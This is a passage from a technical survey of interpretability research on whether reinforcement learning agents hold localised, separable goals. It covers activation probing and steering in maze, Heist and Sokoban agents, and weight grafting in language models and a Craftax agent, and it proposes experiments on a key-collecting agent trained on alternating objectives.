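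One objection is that, because of those spare weights, almost any two objectives pass the test. If a designer overwrote the 10% of weights that collect blue keys with an unrelated skill, such as playing noughts and crosses, the old and new networks would pass even though the weights they share do nothing in either. One reply was that the test should account for how relevant each part is, perhaps by measuring how much information that part shares with the output.

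For the key agent, a cruder fix might be enough. The definition could exclude the common weights if zeroing them leaves the agent as good at collecting keys as before. The definition would also be more informative if it applied to two actual checkpoints, since it currently requires only that suitable networks exist, whether or not training would find them. With both changes, passing would be good evidence that the goal is localised and separable, but would not show that it is reusable, because the definition compares only two objectives.

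### Whether learning can change one part at a time

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, defined modularity as a property of learning. Their question was whether an algorithm can change one part of an agent without also having to change the others. The parts they considered are the functions that give each action its probability or its estimated value. Let $f^k_i$ be the function for action $k$ after $i$ updates, $f_i$ all of these functions together, and $x_i$ the record of what the agent then did. An agent has dynamic modularity if, for any two actions $k$ and $j$,

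$$I\big(f^k_{i+1} : f^j_{i+1} \mid x_i, f_i\big) = 0$$

up to a constant. The quantity $I$ is how much knowing one function would shorten the shortest computer program that produces the other. Dynamic modularity therefore means that someone who knows the old functions and the record learns nothing about one updated function from seeing another.

No program can calculate $I$ in general, so Chang and colleagues found a condition that you can check by drawing a diagram of the algorithm. The condition fails if an intermediate result in the calculation affects more than one update. They proved that dynamic modularity holds exactly when the functions start out independent and the updates satisfy this condition.

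All policy-gradient methods, including PPO, fail because they make the action probabilities add up to 1 by dividing by a total, which is the shared intermediate result. For example, suppose a purple collector has just entered a blue phase. It turns left with probability 0.5, steps forward with probability 0.3 and picks up with probability 0.2, and picking up a purple key has an advantage of −0.85. The basic policy-gradient update changes the scores behind these probabilities in proportion to +0.43 for turning left, +0.26 for stepping forward and −0.68 for picking up. Turning left becomes more likely even though the agent has learned nothing new about turning left.

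Temporal-difference methods instead learn a value for each action by comparing successive predictions. The simplest kind uses predictions only one step ahead. If the predicted value of picking up was 0.95 and the reward was 0.1, the update lowers that value and leaves the others unchanged. The only intermediate result in each update is the best value available in the next state, and two updates share it only if both steps lead to the same state. Chang and colleagues proved that one-step methods therefore satisfy the condition as long as no two steps in an episode lead to the same state. Methods that add up rewards over several steps do not satisfy it, because the sums for different steps overlap. To have dynamic modularity, a one-step method must also use separate weights for each action, which rules out the usual deep versions.

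In experiments on small decision problems, Chang and colleagues compared PPO with a one-step method that has separate networks bid for the right to choose the next action. The agents first learned a sequence of decisions, then had to change just one. The bidding method adapted faster than PPO in all nine versions of the problem. In one version, where only the last of three decisions changed, it adapted 13.9 times as fast.

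In another experiment, closer to alternating objectives, agents learned one task, then a second that required different actions, and then returned to the first. PPO and the bidding method had learned the first task about equally fast, but the bidding method relearned it more than ten times as fast as PPO did. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action relearned it about as fast as the bidding method, although its updates were still linked. PPO's forgetting here therefore seems to have come mainly from sharing weights between actions.

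CatGoddess's agent fails both parts of Chang and colleagues' test. PPO links the agent's updates, and the actions share all of the actor's layers except the last, which contains less than 1% of the actor's weights. The agent still recovered its performance on each colour within 15 rollouts, perhaps because collecting either colour takes the same actions, whereas the two tasks in Chang and colleagues' experiment had no actions in common.

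The proof concerns whether single updates can change individual actions independently. A goal is not an action, so the proof does not rule out a goal module in a PPO agent. Many linked updates could still add up to a change in only the few weights that determine the agent's colour preference. Passing the test also does not guarantee a goal module. If a key-collecting agent had a separate network for each action, the networks for turning, stepping forward and picking up would each have to account for the rewarded colour. Switching that colour from blue to purple would mean changing all of them, so an agent with dynamic modularity could have a less localised goal than one trained with PPO.

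## Looking for goals in an agent's activations

An agent's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers its units produce, change with every observation. Researchers can record these activations while the agent plays, look for patterns that correspond to what it is pursuing, and alter those patterns to see whether it heads somewhere else. They have redirected a maze agent this way by changing a single activation. They have also found that an agent with several targets may not have a separate part for any of them.

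### Reading and editing activations

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. Let $g$ be the list of activations. For each possible answer $k$, the probe calculates a score $w_k \cdot g$, and it picks the answer with the highest score. Training changes the probe's weights $w_k$ but not the network. A probe for the key agent might take the 128 activations of the last hidden layer and predict whether the purple key is to the left or the right.

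A high probe score does not necessarily mean that the agent has computed the answer, because the answer may already be in the observation. The key agent's input has a separate number for "purple object on this square", so a linear probe could find the purple key without any help from the network. To control for this, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained baseline probes on the raw observation alone. If a probe scores much higher on the activations than on the raw observation, the network must have done some of the processing, but it may have done none if the scores are similar.

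The type of probe also affects the results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and tried to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. On 11x11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network 75.7%. So the activations may contain information that a linear probe misses. But a more powerful probe can also do more computation of its own, which makes the baseline more important.

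A network may compute something without using it to choose actions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested this on a Sokoban agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. A probe that predicted which box the agent would push next had an F1 score of 74.2 out of 100 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). But when they edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 5.5% of cases. For a probe that predicted which way boxes would move, the F1 score was 86.4 and the edits worked in 49.3% of cases.

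Such edits are a form of activation steering, which means changing a network's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector to them. The vector can come from a probe, or from the difference between the activations for two observations that differ in one respect. Taufeeque and colleagues used the smallest change that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$. If $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ the probe's weights, the edited activations are

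$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)}{|p|^2}\,p$$

For example, if $h = (3, 0)$ and $p = (1, 2)$, the score is 3. To raise it to 8, the formula adds $(1, 2)$ and gives $h' = (4, 2)$. The edit doesn't change the agent's behavior if $\alpha$ is too low, and the agent starts to act at random if $\alpha$ is too high.

A probe can only find features the researcher chose to look for, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is meant to help with both problems. It is a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations after passing them through a larger set of units, called latents. A penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given observation. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable feature, such as "blue key", even if the original network spread that feature over many units.

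### A maze agent and its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5x5 area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes headed for the top-right corner and sometimes went to the cheese.

The agent's choice was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple model based on three distances was right 82.4%. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for walking distance. They concluded that the agent had at least two goals and that the maze's layout influenced which one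 it pursued.

The network has 15 convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that works roughly like a map of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16x16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps and found 11 channels whose activations were high wherever the cheese was.

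They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the location of the cheese, so they probably carry some other information.

Mini and colleagues then removed the cheese and set one activation in one of these channels to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route to it. Averaged over all squares in 13x13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

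These numbers are less impressive than they look. With a mean of 0.647, the agent has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of walking to a square 20 steps away without a wrong step. With a mean of 0.695, the chance is about 1 in 1,450. The agent may still arrive after a detour, and many squares had above-average values. But placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were also harder to reach, although the edits raised the agent's chances at every distance.

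Steering with vectors had similar limits. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding another vector, for the top-right corner, made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to.

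CatGoddess asked whether such edits change the agent's goal or only its information about where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to encode mainly the presence of cheese at a particular location. Such an edit is somewhat reusable, because it can send the agent to new places. But it can't make the agent prefer another kind of object, and training with a single rewarded object gave the agent no incentive to learn to switch between objects.

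### Three keys and a gem

A master's student at the University of Cape Town extended this work to an agent with several targets. In the game Heist, the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order, unlocking a door with each, to reach a gem, though some levels have fewer keys. The student trained a small convolutional network with PPO for about 800 million timesteps, until it won almost every game. Unlike CatGoddess's agent, this one can see which keys are left, so its observation shows what to go for next.

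To find out how the network distinguishes its targets, the student recorded the agent's activations as it walked through a T-shaped maze towards an object, then swapped the object at each step while keeping everything else the same. The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, but their average activations differed consistently between objects. These averages rose and fell together during the walk, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one. High correlations are unsurprising when the images differ by only one object. The consistent difference in level is more informative because it suggests that the network represents which object is present by the strength of a shared signal.

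If so, changing the strength should change the target. To test this, the student put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm, and added the same number to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key first in 93% of trials |
| conv4a (late) | +4.8 | Green key first in 94% |
| conv4a (late) | −5.8 | Red key first in 52% |
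| conv2a (early) | +0.30 | Red key first in 75% |
| conv2a (early) | +0.40 | Gem first in 12.2% |

In the first layer, the best offset made the agent choose the gem in 50% of trials. The agent could generally still navigate, although it more often collected nothing when the offsets were large. The student found this method much more precise than steering with vectors like those of Mini and colleagues. But the targets follow no simple order. The red key requires a negative offset in one layer and a positive one in another, and nobody could have predicted these values without trying them.

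The student suggests that negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end as the agent collected its targets. Adding a positive number might therefore make the network respond as though the agent had already collected the blue key. This fits the switch to the green key but doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red one, which the student was also unsure about.

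A more direct test supports the idea that the marks have a spatial role. The student set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze, and the agent always went to the fourth. The maze itself had not changed, so the agent could still have entered the other arms. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent kept avoiding the arms with zeroed activations, whatever they contained. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels produced this effect every time. The intervention therefore controls where the agent goes without specifying what it should collect there.

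Probes gave similar results. In the middle convolutional layers, they identified the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy. Later layers contained less information about the target and slightly more about which way to move. Because the image shows which keys remain, high accuracy alone does not mean that the network has computed a goal. A probe on the first layer scored only 20%, perhaps partly because it was hard to train. It had access to some individual channels that detected particular objects with more than 90% accuracy, so its low score does not establish that later layers are needed to identify the target.

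The network might still have had separate features for the three keys and the gem, packed into the same channels. To check, the student trained sparse autoencoders with four times as many latents as there were channels. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction hardly affected the agent's performance, so the autoencoders had captured nearly all the information that mattered for performance. Yet the student found no latents dedicated to one object. A single latent could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on how strongly the student activated it.

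This is separable control without a module for each goal. In a simplified version of the network, later layers would send the agent to the blue key when a number, $z$, is below 0, to the green key when it is between 0 and 5, and to the red key when it is above 5. Changing $z$ would change the target without impairing the agent's walking, but the network would have no separate part for the green key that could be removed or copied into another agent. There might also be no value of $z$ that sends the agent to a target it never had in training. The real network is more complicated, since the offsets change a whole layer at once and work in every convolutional layer. Its goal is largely separable, but the offsets give no evidence that it is localised. They also give no evidence that it is reusable, because all the targets were familiar from training.

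The study also covers only one game and one small architecture, and most of the results come from a single checkpoint. The negative marks appeared in other checkpoints too, but the roles of particular channels changed during training. Most of the successful edits to single channels and latents needed activations beyond the 99.9th percentile of those in normal play. Such edits may work by a route the network never normally uses. Setting activations to zero is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

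### Planning in Sokoban agents

None of these edits requires the agent to plan, but Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search requires the network to contain one. The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a search comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. This gives an agent that looks ahead a large advantage.

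Bush and colleagues studied an agent with no built-in model of the game. It uses a type of recurrent network called DRC, which keeps a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move. For every square of the board, they trained a probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box from there, if at all. The probes did far better than baselines that used the raw observation. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before its first move.

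To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could push a box to a target by either a short route or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short route. They then added probe vectors that marked the short route as unused and pointed the box along the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases. In the layer with the best result, random vectors of similar size succeeded in 4.1% of cases. Similar interventions to change the agent's own walking route succeeded in up to 98.8% of cases.

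An agent can have a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used a probe to predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. But they found no sign that the agent held several plans at once and compared their values, and they concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced how a network of the same type builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels represent future movements, many of them in a single direction.

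1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent switch on these channels in neighbouring squares.
2. Connections between the channels extend the paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase it.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

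Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier timesteps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 reduced the share by 10.5%. When the researchers cut the connections that let one direction suppress another, both paths stayed active. This suppression is the kind of competition that the 2024 study had failed to find. The researchers described the network as a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Whether the description fits depends on what counts as optimising, because the network seems to favour whichever path connects to a target first rather than calculating what each would earn.

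Retargeting this agent depends on finding where its goal is represented. Bush and colleagues' edits changed the route, but the boxes still went to the usual targets. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next target, but edits based on it worked in only 4.6% of cases on average, or 13.2% when they counted the best result. The probe was not very accurate, so a better one might have worked more often. But the process described above suggests that the edits may also have failed because the goal lies mostly in the filters that start paths at target squares. If so, retargeting the planner would mean changing which objects those filters respond to, much like swapping the key agent's colour inputs.

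There is weaker evidence of planning in other agents. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained a recurrent agent with PPO to find food and water in a large grid world. They could use its internal state to predict its position at least 50 to 100 timesteps ahead. This is compatible with planning, but the agent's position might also be predictable because it has regular habits.

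Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict their language model's next moves from its activations. The decoder got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before the model had written out its reasoning, and in 66.5% afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, however, because a route to a goal seldom doubles back. Replacing activations in every layer changed the model's choices, but replacing them in a single layer did not, so information about the goal may be spread widely through the model.

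CatGoddess's agent has much less need to plan. It can reach any key on its 4x4 grid in a few steps, and because it has no memory, it would have to plan from scratch at every timestep.

### Comparing one checkpoint with the next

The methods used on the Heist agent won't work unchanged on an agent trained with uncued alternating objectives. In Heist, the image shows the current target, so the activations within a single checkpoint can reflect it. CatGoddess's agent has no such cue, and its activations depend only on the current view and its weights. A probe trained on one checkpoint to tell whether blue or purple is being rewarded will therefore do no better than chance. This would be true even if the agent had a perfect goal module, so the probe's failure would not be evidence against one.

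Any trace of the objective must be a difference between checkpoints. A probe could easily learn to tell a blue checkpoint from a purple one, but perhaps only because 480 updates had changed the network in ways unrelated to colour. To rule this out, the researcher could train the probe on some pairs of checkpoints and test it on later pairs. Comparing checkpoints from a run in which the objective stayed the same for two phases would also show how much the activations drift without a switch.

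A more informative approach is to show the same views to a blue checkpoint and the purple checkpoint that follows it. For each view $x$, let $d(x)$ be the purple checkpoint's activations in some layer minus the blue checkpoint's. The share of the change that is common to all views is

$$S = \frac{|\text{mean of } d|^2}{\text{mean of } |d|^2}$$

If the differences for two views are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, their mean is $(2, 2)$, and $S = 8/10 = 0.8$. A value near 1 means the switch shifts the activations in nearly the same way whatever the agent sees, as might happen if the agent stored the target colour as a setting. A value near 0 means the shift depends on the view, as it would if PPO had adjusted many separate habits.

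The researcher could then add the mean difference to the blue checkpoint's activations and see whether it starts collecting purple keys without hitting the ball more often. A random vector of the same length would serve as a control. In a network of this kind, adding a fixed vector $v$ to one layer is equivalent to changing the biases of the next, the constants added to each unit's input, because

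$$W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv)$$

If adding a single vector can switch the agent's colour preference, changing at most 128 biases can do the same, and PPO could have learned to make that change in every phase. If no vector works, the preference may still be localised, but in a form that varies with what the agent sees.

Probes can also test for a shared representation of the target. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the direction of the blue key from the last hidden layer of a blue checkpoint, then applies it unchanged to the next purple checkpoint. If the network uses one representation for the direction of the current target key, the probe should now give the direction of the purple key. If the network represents the two colours separately, the probe should keep pointing to the blue key or stop working. If it stops working, the researcher can test it on the next blue checkpoint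 to see whether drift in the network is the cause. As a baseline, a probe trained on the raw observation would always point to the blue key, so a switch to purple would have to come from the network.

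## Looking for goals in an agent's weights

Because CatGoddess's training was uncued, the agent's change of preference must lie in its weights. A researcher can find every changed weight by subtracting one checkpoint from the next, but it is harder to work out which of them are responsible for the new preference. One way to test this is weight grafting, which involves copying selected weights from one trained network into another.

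### How weight grafting works

Let $\theta_B$ be the weights of a blue checkpoint and $\theta_P$ those of the next purple one. A mask $m$ has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave alone. The grafted network has the weights

$$\theta_B + m \odot (\theta_P - \theta_B)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose a tiny network has the blue weights $(1.0, 0.5, -0.2)$ and the purple weights $(1.1, 0.5, 0.7)$. The change is $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$, and copying only the largest entry gives $(1.0, 0.5, 0.7)$. The researcher ranks the weights by how much they changed, copies the top 0.1%, then the top 1% and so on, and measures the agent's return under each objective every time. There is no training after the copying. If a small graft makes the blue collector go for purple keys as reliably as the purple checkpoint does, the copied weights are enough to change its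 preference.

The method comes from research on language models. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) studied where a model stores a skill learned through fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). They fine-tuned the model RoBERTa on 13 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and grafted some of the new weights onto the original model. Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, were enough to recover at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. With the larger of two training sets, average accuracy on single-sentence tasks was 91.3% after grafting and 92% after full fine-tuning. On tasks that compared two sentences, it was 80.9% and 84.3%.

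Panigrahi and colleagues chose these weights by starting with the ones that had changed most, then adjusting the mask by gradient descent to improve performance on the task. For very small grafts, this worked much better than ranking weights by size of change alone. A weight can change a lot and matter little, for example because its input is nearly always zero. So if a graft of the most-changed weights fails, a graft of better-chosen weights might still succeed.

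Small grafts worked when the researchers fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent but not when they used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Adding a penalty on the total absolute change in the weights made small grafts work with AdamW too. PPO programs usually train with AdamW or its relative Adam, so a key agent trained in the ordinary way may not have a small graft that works.

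Results were more encouraging when Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a single model on eight datasets at once. Small grafts then worked even with AdamW and no penalty. The weights for different tasks overlapped little, though similar tasks shared somewhat more. Grafting one task's weights helped mainly with that task and similar ones, and combining the weights for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the group's accuracy gains. The researchers speculated that having to do several tasks encourages a model to localise its skills. But this model learned all its tasks together, and the kind of text differed between tasks. The key agent learns its two objectives in turn and sees the same views under both, so it has to overwrite one preference with the other.

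### Why reinforcement learning seems to change few weights

If reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged, subtracting two checkpoints would narrow the search for goals. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, had changed 85% or more. The researchers then repeated two reinforcement learning runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models did at least as well as the originals and ended with almost the same weights.

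Much of this effect comes from rounding. Large models usually use a number format called BF16, which has only two or three significant digits. Rounding to this format erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical learning rate for this kind of training, one update moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, so a visible change would take about 26 updates in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this in five models learning to solve maths problems. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. Changes can build up over many steps if the program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights. This fits the finding in *Sparsity Curse* (2026)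 that the share of unchanged weights fell as PPO training went on.

Rounding does not explain where the visible changes occur. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, an average of about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. When they raised the learning rate, the apparent sparsity of the changes largely disappeared. They concluded that the starting model steers updates towards certain regions, and that low precision hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

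CatGoddess's agent is unlikely to show this kind of sparsity. Small networks normally use 32-bit numbers, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that 32-bit updates can change every weight. Weight decay also shrinks all the weights at each of the 480 updates in a phase. Counting the weights that differ between a blue checkpoint and a purple one would therefore reveal little about the goal.

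Even a truly sparse change to the weights need not be a goal setting. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to each weight matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank in the four models they checked. A rank-one change lies along a single direction, as in the linear model of alternating goals, whereas a full-rank change takes many independent directions to describe. Only a minority of these models' weights had changed, but the changes were more complicated than one would expect from adjusting a single setting.

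### Grafting goals in Craftax

In 2025, a researcher in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme applied grafting to a reinforcement learning agent in the study *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which it had to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. It received a reward the first time it completed each achievement in a long series. Its network was a transformer, the type used in most language models, with about five million weights and access to a buffer of past observations. The agent trained with PPO for one billion steps.

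The researcher first looked for goals in the agent's activations by training linear probes to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. These probes did no better than probes trained on the raw observation, and steering the agent with their vectors did not make it pursue other goals. The researcher took this to mean that the agent had no explicit representation of its goal, but the result rules out only representations of these particular quantities that a linear probe could read.

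Editing the weights worked much better. The researcher used 12 new reward schemes, each of which rewarded only one thing:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
- placing stone on water or lava.

For each scheme, the researcher fine-tuned the original agent for another 50 million timesteps, with a heavy penalty on the absolute change in its weights. The researcher then copied the most-changed weights into the original agent and measured its average return over 1,000 episodes. Grafting between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) made the original agent do as well on the new objective as the fully fine-tuned one. *Searching for Goals*, another version of the write-up, includes an example of an agent that builds bridges across water after a graft of 1% of the weights.

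Some of these objectives take several steps. To get coal, for instance, an agent must first make a stone pickaxe. The original agent could already do most of these things, because its training had rewarded all but the two stone-placing tasks, and placing stone had been useful for getting around. The grafts therefore seem to change how the agent uses skills it already had.

The weights that changed most for different objectives overlapped noticeably, in a pattern that made intuitive sense. For example, hunting zombies and hunting skeletons shared many of these weights, and both tasks require exploring, surviving and fighting. The researcher also fine-tuned the agent on each objective with five different environment seeds, and the 25,000 most-changed weights from each run again overlapped significantly. If those weights had been chosen at random, the expected number common to all five runs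 would have been close to zero. The researcher saw this as evidence that at least some of the weights corresponded to the objective.

That baseline is too easy to beat because all five runs started from the same trained agent, and the language model results suggest that the starting network influences which weights change, whatever the training is for. Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed between two runs and found that about 60% of the weights updated in one run had also been updated in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When they changed the seed, the data and the algorithm together, the overlap was 59% of one run's updated weights and 33% of the other's, still well above the 23% and 13% expected by chance.

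A better baseline for Craftax would be the overlap between runs with different objectives. But the study's two overlap figures are not directly comparable, because it compared objectives in pairs and seeds in groups of five. If each of the top weights in one run had a 70% chance of appearing in any other run with the same objective, two runs would share 70% of their top weights, but all five would share only $0.7^4$, or about 24%. Testing whether the weights are specific to an objective would require comparing pairs of runs with the same objective to pairs with different objectives.

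Combining grafts gave clearer evidence about how the agent stores its goals. The researcher grafted the weights for two objectives at once, averaging any weights that appeared in both sets. The agent then mostly pursued both objectives. If the network stored its current goal in a single place, the two grafts would have had different values for the same weights, and the average might have matched neither goal. The result fits better with separate groups of weights that each strengthen one kind of behaviour.

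The researcher similarly concluded that the grafted weights might evaluate how attractive each action is for a particular goal, but probably through immediate associations rather than long-term planning. Fine-tuning an agent to gather coal might only strengthen coal-gathering reflexes it already had. The agent did not seem to have a shared set of goal weights that could be set to any target, so it was unclear how the method could give it an arbitrary new goal. The researcher suggested that this might matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned something about almost any goal a designer would want.

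The penalty on weight changes also limits what we can learn from the study about where ordinary training puts a goal, because it pushes fine-tuning towards solutions that change few weights. The small grafts show that such solutions exist, but not that the original agent used those weights to choose its goals. Wang and Veitch (2025) demonstrated this problem in language models. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, they searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues could change a fact stored in a language model by editing weights outside the place where a standard method had located it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, also challenged the assumed link between where knowledge is located and which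 edits work, in research on removing knowledge from models.

The method is also only a partial form of retargeting, because it has to copy from an agent already trained on the new objective. It could not have made the Craftax agent pursue a target that no agent had been trained on.

### Grafts between blue and purple checkpoints

The key agent is easier to study in one respect, because alternating training already provides pairs of checkpoints with different preferences, without extra fine-tuning. The actor has about 98,000 weights, so the top 0.1% of changes covers about 98 weights and the top 1% about 980. The researcher would copy the top changes from a purple checkpoint into the blue one before it, then do the reverse, and count how many episodes end with each colour of key or with a collision.

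How many weights would have to be copied if the preference were spread evenly? Suppose the blue checkpoint chooses the purple key over the blue one 5% of the time, and the purple checkpoint does so 95% of the time. The logarithm of the odds of choosing purple then rises from about −3 to +3. If every changed weight contributes equally and the contributions simply add up, copying a share $q$ of the weights gives log-odds of

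$$-3 + 6q$$

The agent becomes indifferent when $q$ is 0.5, so about half the weights would have to be copied before it began to prefer purple. A switch after copying 1% of them would indicate strong localisation. Real contributions will not add up so neatly, but copying random sets of weights would measure the actual baseline.

The top 1% of changes are by definition the largest, so they alter the network much more than a random 1% does, and they might work better only for that reason. The researcher should therefore also test random changes scaled up to the same total size.

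Another control tests for drift, which can make a grafted agent behave unlike either checkpoint. Suppose that two weights, $u$ and $v$, affect an action only through their product. If both change from 1 to −1 during a phase, the product is still 1 and the agent behaves as before. Copying only $u$ makes the product −1 and reverses the effect. To see how often this happens, the researcher can train the blue checkpoint for another phase on the blue objective, then graft the largest weight changes from that phase. These same-colour grafts should not change the agent's preference. If they often produce purple collectors, the effect of the main graft is weak evidence about the objective.

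| Changes copied into the blue checkpoint | Result if a few weights hold the preference |
|---|---|
| Largest changes from the next purple phase | Collects purple, with no more collisions than before |
| All the other changes from that purple phase | Still collects blue |
| Random changes from that phase, scaled to the same size | Still collects blue |
| Largest changes from an extra blue phase | Still collects blue |

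The second row tests whether the top weights are necessary as well as sufficient. If both the top 1% and the remaining 99% can make the agent prefer purple, the network contains the preference in more than one place.

A researcher who learns the mask by gradient descent, as Panigrahi and colleagues did, should also test it on later pairs of checkpoints without adjusting it. With 98,000 weights to choose from, the search may find a combination that happens to work for only one pair. A goal module with a fixed location would pass this test. If every pair needs a different mask, the agent may be storing its preference in a new place each time, as the simulated gene networks did.

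Ranking individual weights could also miss a goal that is simple but not sparse. A rank-one change to a 128-by-128 matrix can alter all 16,384 weights slightly, although 256 numbers are enough to describe it. To look for such a change, the researcher can split the difference between two checkpoints into directions, using singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

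The researcher copies the terms in order of size, starting with the largest. If the largest term alone switches the agent's preferred colour and the largest term from an extra blue phase does not, the preference is separable even though no small set of weights contains it.

These grafts involve only blue and purple, so they don't test for a slot that could hold any colour. To do that, the researcher could borrow the Craftax design and fine-tune copies of one blue checkpoint separately on purple, yellow and green. If the colours share a slot, the same weights should change each time but take different values. If the agent instead has separate habits for each colour, most of the weights that increase its attraction to yellow should be different weights from those that increase its attraction to green.

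### Exchanging the colour inputs

Even if a graft produced an agent that collects yellow, it might not have transferred a goal, because swapping the input weights for blue and yellow can also turn any agent that collects blue into one that collects yellow. A short proof follows.

Let $x$ be the list of zeros and ones that the actor receives, and let $W$ be the matrix of weights in its first layer. Let $f$ stand for everything that happens afterwards, including the biases, the later layers and the conversion into action probabilities. The original policy is then $f(Wx)$. Now let $P$ be the matrix that exchanges the "blue" and "yellow" entries for every visible square. Multiplying $W$ by $P$ exchanges the corresponding columns of weights. The edited policy is

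$$f\big((WP)x\big) = f\big(W(Px)\big)$$

so in any view, the edited agent acts exactly as the original would if every blue object were yellow and every yellow object blue. If a unit's weights are 3 for blue and −1 for yellow on some square, a yellow key there contributes −1 before the exchange and 3 after it.

The returns match as well. Each episode with a yellow key for the edited agent has a counterpart for the original agent in which the blue and yellow keys have swapped colours. At the start, both agents have the same probability of taking each action. Colour doesn't affect how the agent or the ball moves, so the two episodes continue to match at every timestep, and the edited agent picks up the yellow key whenever the original picks up the blue one. The game places keys without regard to colour, so both starting layouts are equally likely. If the original agent collects blue in 94% of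 episodes with a yellow key present, the edited agent will collect yellow in 94% of them.

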